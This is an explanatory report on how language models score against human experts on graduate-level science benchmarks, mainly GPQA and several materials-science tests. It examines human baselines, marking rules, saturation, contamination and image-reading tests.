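# How language models compare with human experts on specialised science questions, and how far the results carry across fields

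## What does it mean for a model to match experts?

Large language models are programs that learn from very large bodies of text and write text in reply to a prompt. Since about 2023, their developers and a growing number of academics have tested them on questions that normally take graduate training to answer, in fields such as materials science, chemistry, biology and physics, and in subfields as narrow as polymers or welding. A benchmark is a fixed set of such questions with a fixed way of marking the answers. Some benchmarks also come with scores from people trained in the field, which let people say that a model "matches" or "beats" human experts.

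### The parts of a comparison

A comparison between a model and experts has five parts: a set of questions, a standard for marking, a model run, a human baseline, and the difference between the two scores.

Most questions are multiple-choice, numerical or free-form. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to mark, but random guessing among four options scores 25% on average. If people guess at random whenever they do not know an answer, a score of s means they knew about (s − 0.25) / 0.75 of the answers, so someone who scores 40% knew about 20%.

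A numerical question requires a number or a formula, while a free-form question requires an explanation. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both from a set of problems that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, built with science-olympiad medallists and research scientists. In the numerical example, two large masses circle each other, and the solver has to find a point where a small third mass would stay put. The free-form example concerns a conducting polymer, and a good answer must justify the two-stage synthesis, give the mechanism and connect the polymer's structure to its conductivity.

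A marker needs only an answer key for multiple-choice and numerical questions, but free-form answers need a rubric that lists what an answer must contain to earn credit. In the free-form half of FrontierScience, another language model marks each answer against a ten-point rubric, and a score of seven or more counts as a success.

Testers choose the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts the model gets, how long it may reason, and whether it works closed-book (without the web, papers or software) or open-book (with some of them). *GPQA Diamond* (2026), by the testing company Vals AI, describes a typical closed-book run. The model receives a question, four options and an instruction to reason step by step and end with a set sentence naming the letter of its answer. A program then searches the reply for that sentence.

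Scoring choices can affect results more than differences between models do. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declines some scientific questions under the company's protective policies. Vals AI gave it 93.18% on the benchmark when an older Claude model answered the questions it declined. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the score drops to 55.56% if refusals count as failures.

The human baseline is the score that a stated group of people obtained on the same questions under stated conditions. Both the group and the conditions matter, but published work often neglects the conditions. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for judging benchmarks, gives full marks on this point only if the makers explain how they obtained the human score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, also requires a measure of uncertainty and an explanation of any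 difference between the test people took and the test the model took.

### GPQA

The best-documented example is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A). David Rein, Betty Li Hou and six colleagues (listed in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*) released it in November 2023. It has four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. "Google-proof" means that a clever non-expert with a search engine should still get the questions wrong.

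In one question, the solver must use the lifetimes of two quantum states to choose which of four energy gaps would let an experimenter tell the states apart. The solver has to recall that a short-lived state has an uncertain energy, and that the uncertainty is roughly Planck's constant (divided by 2π) over the lifetime. For a lifetime of a billionth of a second, the uncertainty is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only one option is larger. The arithmetic is trivial, but a search engine is not much help to someone who doesn't know which principle applies.

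In a later post on a blog hosted by New York University, one of the authors described how the team made the questions. An expert spent about half an hour writing each question. Another expert in the same domain tried to answer it and commented, the writer revised it once, and a further expert tried the revised version. Three skilled non-experts then attempted it with unrestricted web access. The experts held PhDs or were working towards them, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), while the non-experts had PhDs in other sciences. Pay came to almost $100 an hour, with large bonuses for correct answers, so everyone had reason to try hard. The non-experts spent over 35 minutes on an average question.

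The experts scored 65% and the non-experts 34%. Correcting for guessing with the formula above gives about 53% and 12%, so more than half an hour per question with full web access helped the non-experts very little.

The authors also read the experts' wrong answers. In a quarter of them, the expert had acknowledged or described a slip. Counting those answers as correct would add about 9 points to the experts' 65%, giving a second figure of 74%. This is an estimate of how often experts would agree with the answer key if they made no careless mistakes, not a score that anyone achieved.

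### Why several expert scores are in circulation

Almost all model developers report results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions, rather than on the full GPQA collection of 546 or a filtered version of 448. A question could enter Diamond only if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake. At least two of the three non-experts also had to get it wrong.

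This filter selects clearer questions, but it makes the original human baseline unreliable. Experts' correct answers were the condition for including a question in Diamond, so their average on it has to be high. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI, puts that average at 81.2%.

In 2024 OpenAI avoided the problem by recruiting its own experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, according to its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The text of the announcement does not give their average score, but a news report excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* puts it at just under 70%.

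| Expert score | Who answered | Which questions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | GPQA's original experts | All questions collected | NYU |
| 74% | The same, discounting admitted slips | All questions collected | NYU |
| 81.2% | GPQA's original experts | Diamond | Stanford HAI |
| Just under 70% | Experts recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | Human Progress |

Writers often mix these up. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI attribute an expert baseline of 70% to the GPQA paper, but that paper's headline figure was 65%. The 70% fits the score of the experts OpenAI later recruited. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, and *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, both give the 65% expert score and the 34% non-expert score as results for Diamond. The 34% cannot be right for Diamond. If at most one non-expert in three answered each question correctly, their average on that set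 cannot exceed 33.3%.

The figure of about 70% is probably the fairest for judging a model on Diamond, because OpenAI's recruits had no part in choosing the questions. It is also the least documented, as OpenAI did not state in its announcement how many people took part, how long they had or what they could look up.

### From 39% to 96%

When GPQA came out in November 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39%, equivalent to knowing under a fifth of the answers after correction for guessing. By September 2024, its successor GPT-4o scored 50.6% on Diamond. That month OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It scored 77.3% with a single attempt per question and 78.0% when the most common of 64 answers was counted. OpenAI described it as the first model to surpass human experts on the benchmark.

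Whether o1 was the first model to beat the experts depends on which expert score is used. It beat the 70% figure, but Stanford HAI uses 81.2% and so credits OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% in late 2024. The o1 result is also less secure than it looked. When Vals AI ran the model under its own conditions, it scored 73.2%, only about three points above the lower expert figure. OpenAI had let the model reason for as long as its settings allowed, which may explain why OpenAI's result was higher.

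Developers do not generally appear to inflate these scores. The research group Epoch AI compared the published Diamond scores of eight models from 2023 to 2025 with its own runs and found differences of less than three points in every case, about what chance would produce. A typical run had a standard error of two to three points, so small leads may also be due to chance.

The dispute over baselines stopped mattering in late 2025, when GPT-5.2 reached 92%, above every expert figure in the table. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 96.0% for the model of that name, and Artificial Analysis independently measured 96.3%.

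By then the benchmark had reached saturation, meaning that the best models scored too high for the test to distinguish between them. The top three models on the Vals AI list of 1 September 2026 were within 0.75 percentage points of each other, a gap of one and a half questions, since each Diamond question is worth half a point. Some of the questions probably also contain errors, as acknowledged in the NYU post, so it is unclear what the last few points measure.

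In May, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) treated GPQA as the prime example of a worn-out test. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its overall index in September. Google DeepMind's November results table for Gemini 4 also omits it. The September scores are therefore among the last in the series, and most models released since then have no GPQA score.

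GPQA has also been public for three years, so its questions or answers may have entered models' training data, a problem known as contamination. A contaminated model may remember an answer that it could not have worked out. Test makers now keep some questions private for this reason. Private test material makes up 40% of the weight in the revised Artificial Analysis index, and Wang and colleagues released 160 of their problems but kept the rest to check for contamination later. Contamination cannot easily explain the whole rise in GPQA scores, because they climbed over many model generations and across many developers, but a score of 96% does not show how much of it comes from memory.

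### Parity and near-parity

Model scores on GPQA rose from far below the human baseline to far above it, and were close to it only briefly. In many studies of specialised fields, a model and a group of experts differ by a few points, so "match" needs a stricter meaning there.

A model matches experts if its score differs from the human baseline, in either direction, by less than a set margin. The testers must choose that margin before they see the model's score, because otherwise they could pick one that gives the result they prefer. A proper test also allows for the uncertainty in both scores. For example, o1-preview, the early version of o1, scored 73.3% against roughly 70% for OpenAI's experts. This would count as parity if OpenAI had set a margin of five points beforehand, but as a lead for the model if the margin had been two points.

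Near-parity is the looser and much more common finding, in which the reported difference is small but nobody set a margin in advance for what counts as a match. One example comes from MMMU, a set of college-level questions that combine text with diagrams, charts and tables, and so need a multimodal model, one that takes images as well as text. Stanford HAI reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 88.2% on it in February 2026, compared with 88.6% for the best human expert. The 0.4-point gap is near-parity because no margin had been set beforehand.

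Comparisons with experts on this benchmark are also worded loosely. In 2024 OpenAI called o1 the first model "competitive with human experts" on MMMU, based on a score of 78.2%. That is ten points below the score of the person Stanford HAI compared Gemini with.

### Three readings of "matches experts"

The headline claim that a model matches or beats experts may mean that it beats the average expert tested, that it beats the best expert tested, or that it has expert competence in the field. Only the first follows directly from comparing two scores.

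A score of 96% on GPQA Diamond is about 26 points above OpenAI's experts and 15 above the original ones, so the claim that models match experts on this test now holds with either baseline. But it still concerns particular people working under particular conditions. According to the NYU post, people with the deepest expertise are hard to recruit because they mostly have good jobs and little interest in extra income. The post's rough budget allowed an expert 15 minutes to check a question, whereas OpenAI reports its model's best score at any level of reasoning effort.

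To claim that a model beats the best expert, one needs individual scores. A group averages 70% if everyone scores 70%, or if half score 90% and half score 50%. A model at 80% would beat everyone in the first group but only half of the second. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a paper on language understanding, recommended publishing each person's answers so that readers could work out the best and worst scores. On GPQA, even those answers would not identify a single best expert, because the original experts answered questions only in their own domains. A chemist who tried the physics questions did so as a skilled non-expert, so nobody has an expert score on the whole test. A fair comparison would match the model with each expert on that expert's own questions, and some experts may well have got all of theirs right.

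A claim of expert competence covers much more than the test measures. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that o1's result did not make it more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. Its breakdown by subject supports this caution. On single attempts, o1 scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry, so the headline figure of 77% did not describe any of the three fields well.

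Later models have closed much of that gap on multiple-choice questions, but they still score lower on other kinds of task. GPT-5.2 scored 92% on GPQA, 77% on the olympiad-style problems in FrontierScience and 25% on its research problems, whose writers expected each to take a scientist at least three to five hours. Some of the drop arises because Wang and colleagues discarded or rewrote questions that OpenAI's internal models already handled well, which lowers the scores of related models. GPT-6 Astra shows a similar spread, with 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, 64.6% on a set of scientific computing workflows and 49.3% on OpenAI's internal test of medicinal chemistry. OpenAI lists no human scores beside these results, so until working medicinal chemists take that last test, we can't tell whether 49.3% is above or below expert level.

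## Do models match materials scientists on written questions and calculations?

Materials science is the study of how a material's composition, internal structure and processing determine its properties and uses. It combines physics and chemistry with a lot of engineering. A semiconductor designer needs to know how electrons move through crystals, while a welding engineer needs to know why a joint cracks as it cools. The subfields share some basic ideas, such as crystal structure, but much of their knowledge is separate, and some of it comes from workshops rather than textbooks. A materials scientist with a PhD can therefore be nearly a beginner in much of the field.

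This makes it hard to choose people to compare with a model, and most test makers have not tried. Of five prominent written tests, only two come with human scores, one set from applicants to graduate school and the other from two PhD students.

### The Indian entrance exam

*MaScQA* (Zaki, Jayadeva and colleagues, 2023) collects 650 questions from the Graduate Aptitude Test in Engineering, a national exam for admission to master's and doctoral courses in India. The questions assume an undergraduate degree in the subject. About two-thirds offer a choice of answers, and the other 228 require a numerical answer without options.

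GPT-4 was the best of the three models tested, answering 62.6% of the questions correctly when told to work step by step. It scored 93% on questions that involve matching two lists, but 39% on numerical questions without options. About 72% of its mistakes were conceptual, such as using the wrong relation between atom size and crystal spacing, and the rest were calculation errors.

Zaki and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with real candidates. They used the metallurgical engineering exam papers from 2020 to 2022, because the materials science section has only 25 questions a year. They followed the exam's marking rules, which deduct a third of a question's marks for a wrong answer, except on numerical questions without options.

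| Year | Average candidate | GPT-4 | Qualifying mark | Top candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Not available | 46.5 | 49.2 | 83.0 |
| 2021 | 28.7 | 42.9 | 48.5 | 87.7 |
| 2022 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 46.2 | 77.7 |

GPT-4 scored well above the average candidate but slightly below the qualifying mark. In 2021 and 2022 it got about half the marks of the best candidate. These comparisons are approximate because GPT-4's marks are percentages on 119 technical questions. The candidates' marks presumably cover the whole exam, including a general aptitude section that Zaki and colleagues left out.

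The best models of 2024 did much better on the full set. Bajan and Lambard (2025), in *Exploring the Expertise of Large Language Models in Materials Science*, put 644 of the questions to 15 models, three times each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 83.9% and GPT-4o 83.8%, compared with 16% for random guessing. GPT-4o marked all the answers, including its own. Bajan and Lambard checked its marking of four other models by hand and found it was right about 98% of the time.

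They did not compare these models with exam candidates, but we can roughly estimate their marks. A model that gets 84% of questions right would score about 79 out of 100 even if it lost a third of a question's marks for each wrong answer. That is far above the qualifying marks and close to those of the top candidates. The estimate is probably too high, since the same calculation gives GPT-4 about 50 marks and it actually got 43. The metallurgy questions seem to have been harder for it than the rest. Even so, the 2024 models would very likely have qualified.

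The MaScQA exam is now too easy to be informative. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierMat*, report that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, scores 94.8% on it. The exam also compared models only with people who wanted to start a postgraduate degree.

### High scores without a human baseline

In *MSQA*, Cheung, Shen and colleagues (2025) used language models for almost every step. GPT-4o wrote 1,757 questions based on published papers. Three models, given the relevant part of each paper, drafted answers, and GPT-4o merged the drafts into an answer key. GPT-4o also did the automated grading.

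Grok 3 had the top closed-book score, at 84.8% (84.5% in the paper's abstract). This includes answers that GPT-4o rated "mostly correct". GPT-4o rated only a quarter of Grok 3's answers fully correct, and its ratings agreed with those of human markers just 77% of the time. Grok 3 did much worse on a true-or-false version of the test, where guessing gives 50%, scoring 65% when it answered directly and 71% when it reasoned first.

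Retrieval changed the results more than the choice of model did. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, improved from 51% to 87% when Cheung and colleagues gave it passages from a database of the source papers. This was higher than Grok 3's score without retrieval. Two PhD students checked 50 answers from the answer key and approved about 93% of them, but they did not take the test.

*MatSciBench* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a university exam. It contains 1,340 problems from ten textbooks, sorted into 31 subfields. Every answer is a number or a formula, and a number counts as correct if it is within 5% of the answer key. In one of the easier problems, the solver must calculate the yield strength a steel needs for use in a spring, given its stiffness and the energy it has to absorb. The solver needs to recall that yield strength is the square root of twice the energy times the stiffness,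 which gives 926 megapascals.

On the problems without images, DeepSeek-R1 scored 75.2% and GPT-5 scored 75.0%. Scores were much lower on problems with images. Each of the best models scored about the same across the six broad areas that Zhang and colleagues defined, with DeepSeek-R1 ranging from 72% to 76%.

Newer models do not seem to have improved on this, but the figures are hard to compare. *MatVerse* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 74.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 65.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 59.6% for GPT-5.2. It includes the image problems in these scores and uses fixed rules to mark formulas, whereas Zhang and colleagues had a language model decide whether two formulas were equivalent. In their results, GPT-5 scored about 70% on the problems with and without images combined, ten points above its successor, GPT-5.2. Differences in marking and settings are a likelier explanation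 for this gap than a real decline.

A high score on such a test shows that a model can reproduce most of the answer key, and scores can be used to rank models that took the test under the same conditions. But neither Cheung and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compare the models with people, so their scores don't show whether a materials scientist would have done better or worse. In the entrance exam, GPT-4 got only 43 marks but still beat the average candidate of 2021 by 14 points.

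Raw scores also depend heavily on how hard the test is. Chen and colleagues ran the same small Qwen model on four sets of materials questions. It scored 94.8% on MaScQA, 65.2% on MSQA, 58.4% on MatSciBench and 36.7% on their own new test.

### How OmniMatBench works

The most direct comparison so far is *OmniMatBench* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, May 2026). It contains 3,171 problems in 19 subfields, including some that other tests mostly omit, such as welding, powder materials and gemology. Of these problems, 1,261 are free-form questions and 1,910 are calculations, and some include images or tables.

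Eight doctoral students, 60 other students and five professors built the set from existing teaching and reference material. They recorded the source and solution for each problem, and wrote a rubric of key points and common mistakes for each free-form question. A language model checked the problems for consistency, and experts then reviewed those that passed.

Liu and colleagues mark the free-form questions by comparing the points in an answer with the key points in the rubric. They use three quantities:

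- precision = correctly covered key points / points in the answer
- recall = correctly covered key points / key points in the rubric
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the rubric has five key points, and an answer makes eight points that cover four of them. Precision is 4/8 = 0.5, recall is 4/5 = 0.8, and F1 is 0.62. An answer that made only those four points would have a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. Padding therefore lowers the score, as do omissions and correct points that the rubric's writers didn't think of.

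The automated grader was Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a sample of a tenth of the answers, its F1 scores ranked the answers in much the same order as experts did (a correlation of 0.93). Its score for a single answer was off by 0.12 on average, but such errors matter less over hundreds of answers, as long as they are not all in the same direction.

The calculations have a much stricter standard. Each problem has one or more slots for a number, a formula or a short expression, and a slot counts only if its content equals the reference after basic clean-up:

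- slot accuracy = slots that match the reference exactly / all slots

One problem asks for the proportions of two phases in a copper–zinc alloy at 200°C. The solver reads the zinc content of each phase from a diagram (79% and 65%) and calculates the proportions from where the alloy's zinc content, 75%, lies between them. The answer is 71.4% of one phase and 28.6% of the other. GPT-5.5 answered 30.0% and 70.0%, so both values were marked wrong. An answer of 71.3% would also have been marked wrong, although it is well within MatSciBench's 5% tolerance.

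Some correct answers are also marked wrong. GPT-5.5 lost credit for one slot because it wrote "9 h 40 min" where the key has "9 hours 40 minutes". In a problem on the density of a foam, the expected weight appears to be in pounds, although the question uses only metric units. A perfect solver would therefore score below 100%, but it is unclear by how much.

The overall score is the average of F1 and slot accuracy. The published totals match an unweighted average of the 19 subfield scores, so nanomaterials, with 98 problems, counts as much as electronic information materials, with 231.

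### Models against two PhD students

Liu and colleagues tested 13 models and compared them with a human reference. These are the six best models:

| | Free-form (F1) | Calculations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.443 | 30.10% | 0.372 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.406 | 28.66% | 0.347 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.393 | 25.48% | 0.324 |
| **Human reference** | **0.353** | **26.85%** | **0.311** |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.350 | 24.9% | 0.299 |
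| Grok-4.3 | 0.354 | 22.9% | 0.291 |
| o3 | 0.376 | 19.9% | 0.288 |

Three models beat the human reference overall, but only Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also beat it on calculations. The third, GPT-5.5, was slightly behind on calculations and came out ahead overall because of its free-form answers. So the models' advantage is mostly in explaining things. Five models beat the human F1 score, although Grok-4.3 did so by only 0.001.

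The leads on calculations are small. Claude Opus 4.7 is 3.3 points ahead of the human reference, and that lead may be overstated because its subfield scores in the appendix average 29.1% rather than 30.10%. This is near-parity, since nobody set a margin in advance. The nine-point lead on free-form questions is more substantial.

The evidence on human performance is much weaker than the evidence on the models. The human score is the average of two PhD students with materials backgrounds, who answered a random sample of the problems, while the models answered all of them. Liu and colleagues tried to balance the sample across four broad groups of subfields, but they do not report how many problems it contained, how long the students had or what each student scored.

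If the students' score on calculations came from 100 slots, its standard error would be about 4.4 points, which is larger than Claude's lead. Halving the standard error would take about 400 slots.

The mix of easy and hard problems could also affect the result. Experts labelled each problem as easy, medium or hard, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 39.7% on easy calculations, 7.6% on medium ones and 9.4% on hard ones. If easy problems made up 60% of one sample and 50% of another, a solver with Gemini's accuracy at each level would score about three points higher on the first, which is again about the size of Claude's lead. If the students' sample was slightly easier or harder than the full set, the order of humans and models on calculations could change.

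The students also had to work without language models or outside computing tools. One problem is to calculate how many load cycles an aluminium aircraft part with a small crack will survive, rounded to a whole number, and few engineers would attempt that without a calculator. The models had no tools in the main test either, but they can do long arithmetic in text much faster than a person can on paper.

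The two students also couldn't be specialists in all 19 subfields the test covers, so on many questions they were probably in the same position as GPQA's skilled non-experts, who had PhDs in other subjects.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They describe the reference as a way to show how strict the marking is, and they warn that a higher model score is not evidence that the model surpasses human experts, which seems right. The result shows that the best models of spring 2026 could outscore two doctoral students, on average, over a wide range of materials questions without tools, but it provides very little evidence about how those models compare with an experienced specialist at work.

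### Strong and weak subfields

Claude Opus 4.7's overall score ranged from 0.211 in its worst subfield to 0.557 in its best. Liu and colleagues report that models did better in subfields including metallic materials, materials chemistry and welding. The models did consistently worse in metallurgical engineering, electronic information materials, nanomaterials and the moulding of composites. On calculations alone, they also did better in powder materials and worse in functional materials.

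The free-form results for the four broad groups show a similar pattern:

| Group (F1) | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental materials science | 0.540 | 0.521 | 0.482 |
| Structural and engineering materials | 0.444 | 0.434 | 0.404 |
| Processing and manufacturing | 0.384 | 0.346 | 0.333 |
| Functional and applied materials | 0.407 | 0.327 | 0.361 |

Claude's lower scores in the last two groups come mainly from omissions. Its recall fell from 0.727 in fundamental materials science to 0.461 in both groups, while its precision hardly changed, so its answers were about as relevant as before but left out more of what the experts wanted. In one question on processing, a model had to explain a machine that melts plastic with two screws and then injects it into a mould. It described twin-screw machines in general and missed the injection step.

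Liu and colleagues conclude that models know common concepts better than specialised engineering practice. This is plausible, but welding is a counterexample, because it is one of the most practical subfields of materials science and the models did relatively well on it.

It is also unclear whether models are weak in these subfields compared with people, because Liu and colleagues give only one human F1, 0.353, for all the free-form questions together. Claude scores above that figure in every group, and Gemini scores below it in two. But the students may also have found processing questions harder, so Gemini could still be ahead of them there. A low model score may just mean that the questions are hard or the rubric is long.

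Some subfield scores also depend heavily on very few questions. Nanomaterials has only 11 free-form questions and new energy materials has 16, yet these make up half of each subfield's overall score. Chance results on a few questions could change such a score by several points.

### Supplying formulas and code

Liu and colleagues tested whether models fail at calculations because they don't know the right formula. They gave four models the correct formulas for a sample of 458 questions. The models still had to find the right values in the question, do the arithmetic and fill in the slots. In a harder version, the researchers mixed the correct set of formulas with similar but wrong ones.

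| Model | No help | Correct formulas | Correct formulas among wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.47 | 35.62 | 33.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.37 | 27.98 | 26.01 |
| o3 | 19.73 | 25.92 | 23.65 |
| Intern-S1 Pro | 25.67 | 30.18 | 27.83 |

All four improved, and in most cases they kept around half or more of the gain when they had to pick out the right formulas themselves. So missing formulas are part of the problem. But even the best score was under 36%, which Liu and colleagues attribute to difficulty applying formulas to specific cases. For instance, a model may misread a value from a graph or use a formula whose assumptions don't hold. Strict marking probably also explains some of the remaining failures, since a formula doesn't help a model guess the expected wording or unit.

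In a second trial, on 150 questions from three subfields, three models had to write a Python program, which the testers ran before returning the output. Scores fell from 27.65 to 19.06 for GPT-5.5, from 23.67 to 18.42 for o3, and by about two points for Intern-S1 Pro, a model specialised in science. When the testers also supplied the correct formulas, Intern-S1 Pro returned to its original score, but GPT-5.5 and o3 stayed below theirs.

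Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that arithmetic is not the main difficulty. A program that runs without errors still gives the wrong answer if the model has put the wrong numbers into it. But the set-up may have worsened the results, since the models had to write code straight away, even for problems that don't need any.

On Zhang and colleagues' textbook problems, by contrast, Python raised the scores of four out of five models by one to three points and hardly changed the fifth. The models lacked long built-in reasoning. Such models tend to make more arithmetic errors, so they have more to gain from Python. Textbook problems also usually state their values plainly, which helps.

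When Zhang and colleagues asked the same five models to review and correct their own MatSciBench answers, the models made 342 answers worse and improved only 233. In most of the cases where an answer got worse, the model had found fault with a correct solution. An experienced engineer would often notice that a result is off by a factor of a thousand, but these models could not be relied on to do so. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at checking their work.

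### Scores from late 2026

In November 2026, Zhu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on OmniMatBench, published new results on the benchmark for MatVerse, a model they had trained on about 150,000 examples from materials science. MatVerse scored 24.45% on calculations and an F1 of 0.276 on free-form questions, below the two PhD students on both. The training had raised its calculation score by 2.5 points and slightly lowered its free-form score.

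Claude Opus 4.7 was still the best model on the free-form questions in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, with an unchanged F1 of about 0.44. They did not include GPT-6 Astra or other models from the autumn, so it is not known how far those would exceed the human reference. Scores have risen quickly on other tests, so Claude's lead from May is probably out of date.

MatVerse's results also suggest some caution about subfield scores. It completed all 87 calculations in inorganic non-metallic materials but scored 0%, despite earning a respectable 0.41 on the free-form questions in the same subfield. Since it can explain the subject, the 0% may well be due to a formatting problem.

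Chen and colleagues tested some of the autumn models on 330 new multiple-choice problems from recent academic and industrial research. Most of the problems have more than one correct option, and a single wrong choice reduces the score for that problem to zero. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.3%, and 129 of the problems were solved by none of the five general-purpose models in the main analysis. The usual mistake was to select an outcome that sounded plausible but that the original research had not found.

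Training on materials science helped much more on this test than on OmniMatBench. The small Qwen model rose from 36.7% to 55.4% after further training, mostly on papers about composites and two-dimensional materials. Its new score was within the margin of error of GPT-6 Astra's. Composites also make up a large part of the test, so the model may have improved less in other areas of materials science.

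These problems are probably the closest to a materials scientist's actual work, and leading researchers and industry experts reviewed every one. But the reviewers could see the correct answers and were judging whether the questions were relevant and the wrong options believable. Nobody has reported how many questions the reviewers would have got right on their own.

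## Do models match materials scientists at reading images and plots?

Most of the tests in the previous section give the facts about a material in words and numbers. In a laboratory, materials scientists have to find out those facts themselves, by measuring a sample and interpreting the result. They call this work characterisation, and much of it uses three kinds of technique:

- Electron microscopy forms images with a beam of electrons instead of light, which reveals details down to nanometres and sometimes single atoms.
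- Diffraction sends X-rays or electrons into a crystal. They scatter off the regular layers of atoms and produce peaks or spots at angles that depend on the spacing of the layers.
- Spectroscopy measures which energies of light or X-rays a sample absorbs or emits, which helps to identify its elements and chemical bonds.

Zhu and colleagues reproduce a typical question from MaCBench, a test of image reading in chemistry and materials research. A diffraction plot has peaks at 37.3°, 43.4° and 75.6°, and the answerer has to put them in order of height. That only takes a careful look at the plot. A scientist would go on to calculate the spacing between the layers of atoms:

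- spacing = wavelength / (2 × sin θ), where θ is half the angle shown on the plot

With the copper X-ray source that most laboratories use (wavelength 0.154 nanometres), the first peak corresponds to a spacing of 0.241 nanometres. The scientist would then compare the spacings with those of known crystals.

A model may state the relevant facts correctly and still misread the image. *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a test called MatCha. In one question, a model had to say which of three structures a micrograph of a titanium alloy showed. It correctly explained that a "duplex" structure combines rounded grains with thin plates, but it missed the rounded grains in the image and chose the structure made only of plates.

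Models can also answer without using the picture. *MaterialFigBENCH* (2026), a set of college-level problems that depend on figures, reports a case where GPT-5 said it could not view the figure, while other models guessed from memorised knowledge. A correct guess looks the same as a correct reading of the figure.

There is also some experimental evidence that reading images is a separate skill. McGrath, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *MATRIX*, gave a small model, Qwen2-VL-7B, further training on either materials science text or captioned images from experiments. They then tested it on explaining images and on text-only questions. GPT-5.1 marked the answers from 0 to 1. These are the averages across the types of task:

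| Further training | Image tasks | Text tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Text only | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Captioned images only | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Training on text hardly improved the model's reading of images, and the small gain may be chance, since there were only 50 test images of each type. Training on images helped much more. The model needed correctly matched captions to learn from them: after training on text and images together, it scored 0.62 on diffraction images when the captions matched and 0.34 when they were paired with the wrong images. Skill with text and skill with images do overlap, since training on captioned images also raised the text scores.

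### MatCha: from technique to property

Lai and colleagues built most of MatCha from figures in 340 articles on the Nature platform. GPT-4o wrote 26,891 multiple-choice questions about the figures. The researchers discarded any that three small models answered correctly on all three attempts. Two PhD candidates then reviewed the rest and kept 994. These follow the order of a materials study, from recognising the technique to working out the material's properties. Another 506 questions use existing collections of labelled micrographs, bringing the total to 1,500.

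For the human baseline, doctoral researchers who knew the techniques answered the same questions and scored 88.9% overall. GPT-4o, the best of the 15 models, had a reported score of 59.1%. Lai and colleagues do not say how many researchers took part.

The results for the four stages of the main set are more informative than the totals:

| Stage | Questions | Researchers | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Best model |
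|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the technique and its purpose | 153 | 90.3% | 86.3% | 86.3% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Reading surface structure | 289 | 89.3% | 70.2% | 71.3% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Reading internal structure | 370 | 87.6% | 67.0% | 71.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Inferring properties | 182 | 88.6% | 62.6% | 68.7% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 4 points below the researchers at naming techniques, a gap that could be due to chance because the model's score has a standard error of almost 3 points. But at the next stage Gemini was 19 points behind, and even the best model was 18 points behind. At the last stage, Gemini was 26 points behind.

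The researchers scored between 88% and 90% at every stage, so the later questions were not simply harder for everyone. A likelier explanation for Gemini's lower scores on them is that they depend on details within the image, whereas its general look is often enough to identify the technique. Someone who tested Gemini only on naming techniques could easily have concluded that it reads micrographs about as well as a doctoral researcher.

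### The true gap may be smaller

The totals for the main set look wrong. GPT-4o scored between 66% and 86% on the four stages, but its reported score for all four together is 62.6%. An average cannot be lower than every score that goes into it, and the results table has the same problem for all 15 models.

GPT-4o's stage scores correspond to 131, 204, 265 and 121 correct answers, a total of 721 out of 994, or 72.5%. Adding its results on the labelled micrographs gives about 66% for the whole test, which would reduce its gap with the researchers from 30 points to 23.

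The results for random guessing suggest that the totals are wrong rather than the stage scores. Most of the main questions have four options, so guessing should score about 25%. The reported stage scores for guessing are close to that, at between 20% and 27%, but the reported total is 15.8%. The researchers' total agrees with their stage scores to within a fraction of a point, unlike the models' totals.

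The way Lai and colleagues selected questions also favours people. They removed the questions that three small models always got right, which lowers the scores of those models and probably of similar ones. The PhD candidates also dropped some very simple questions, such as those that only required reading text in the image, but Lai and colleagues do not describe removing any questions because people answered them correctly.

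The answer key also has at least one doubtful entry. In one question, a micrograph shows a region with one crystal structure and two grains that share a second structure but point in different directions. A model answered that there were two distinct lattice structures, because the two grains had the same one, but the answer in the key is three. The model's answer seems at least as defensible, yet GPT-4o, which Lai and colleagues used to classify the errors, attributed it to a lack of materials knowledge. GPT-4o's classification of its own mistakes therefore deserves some caution. In a sample of 100, it attributed 71% to a lack of materials knowledge and 27% to faulty perception.

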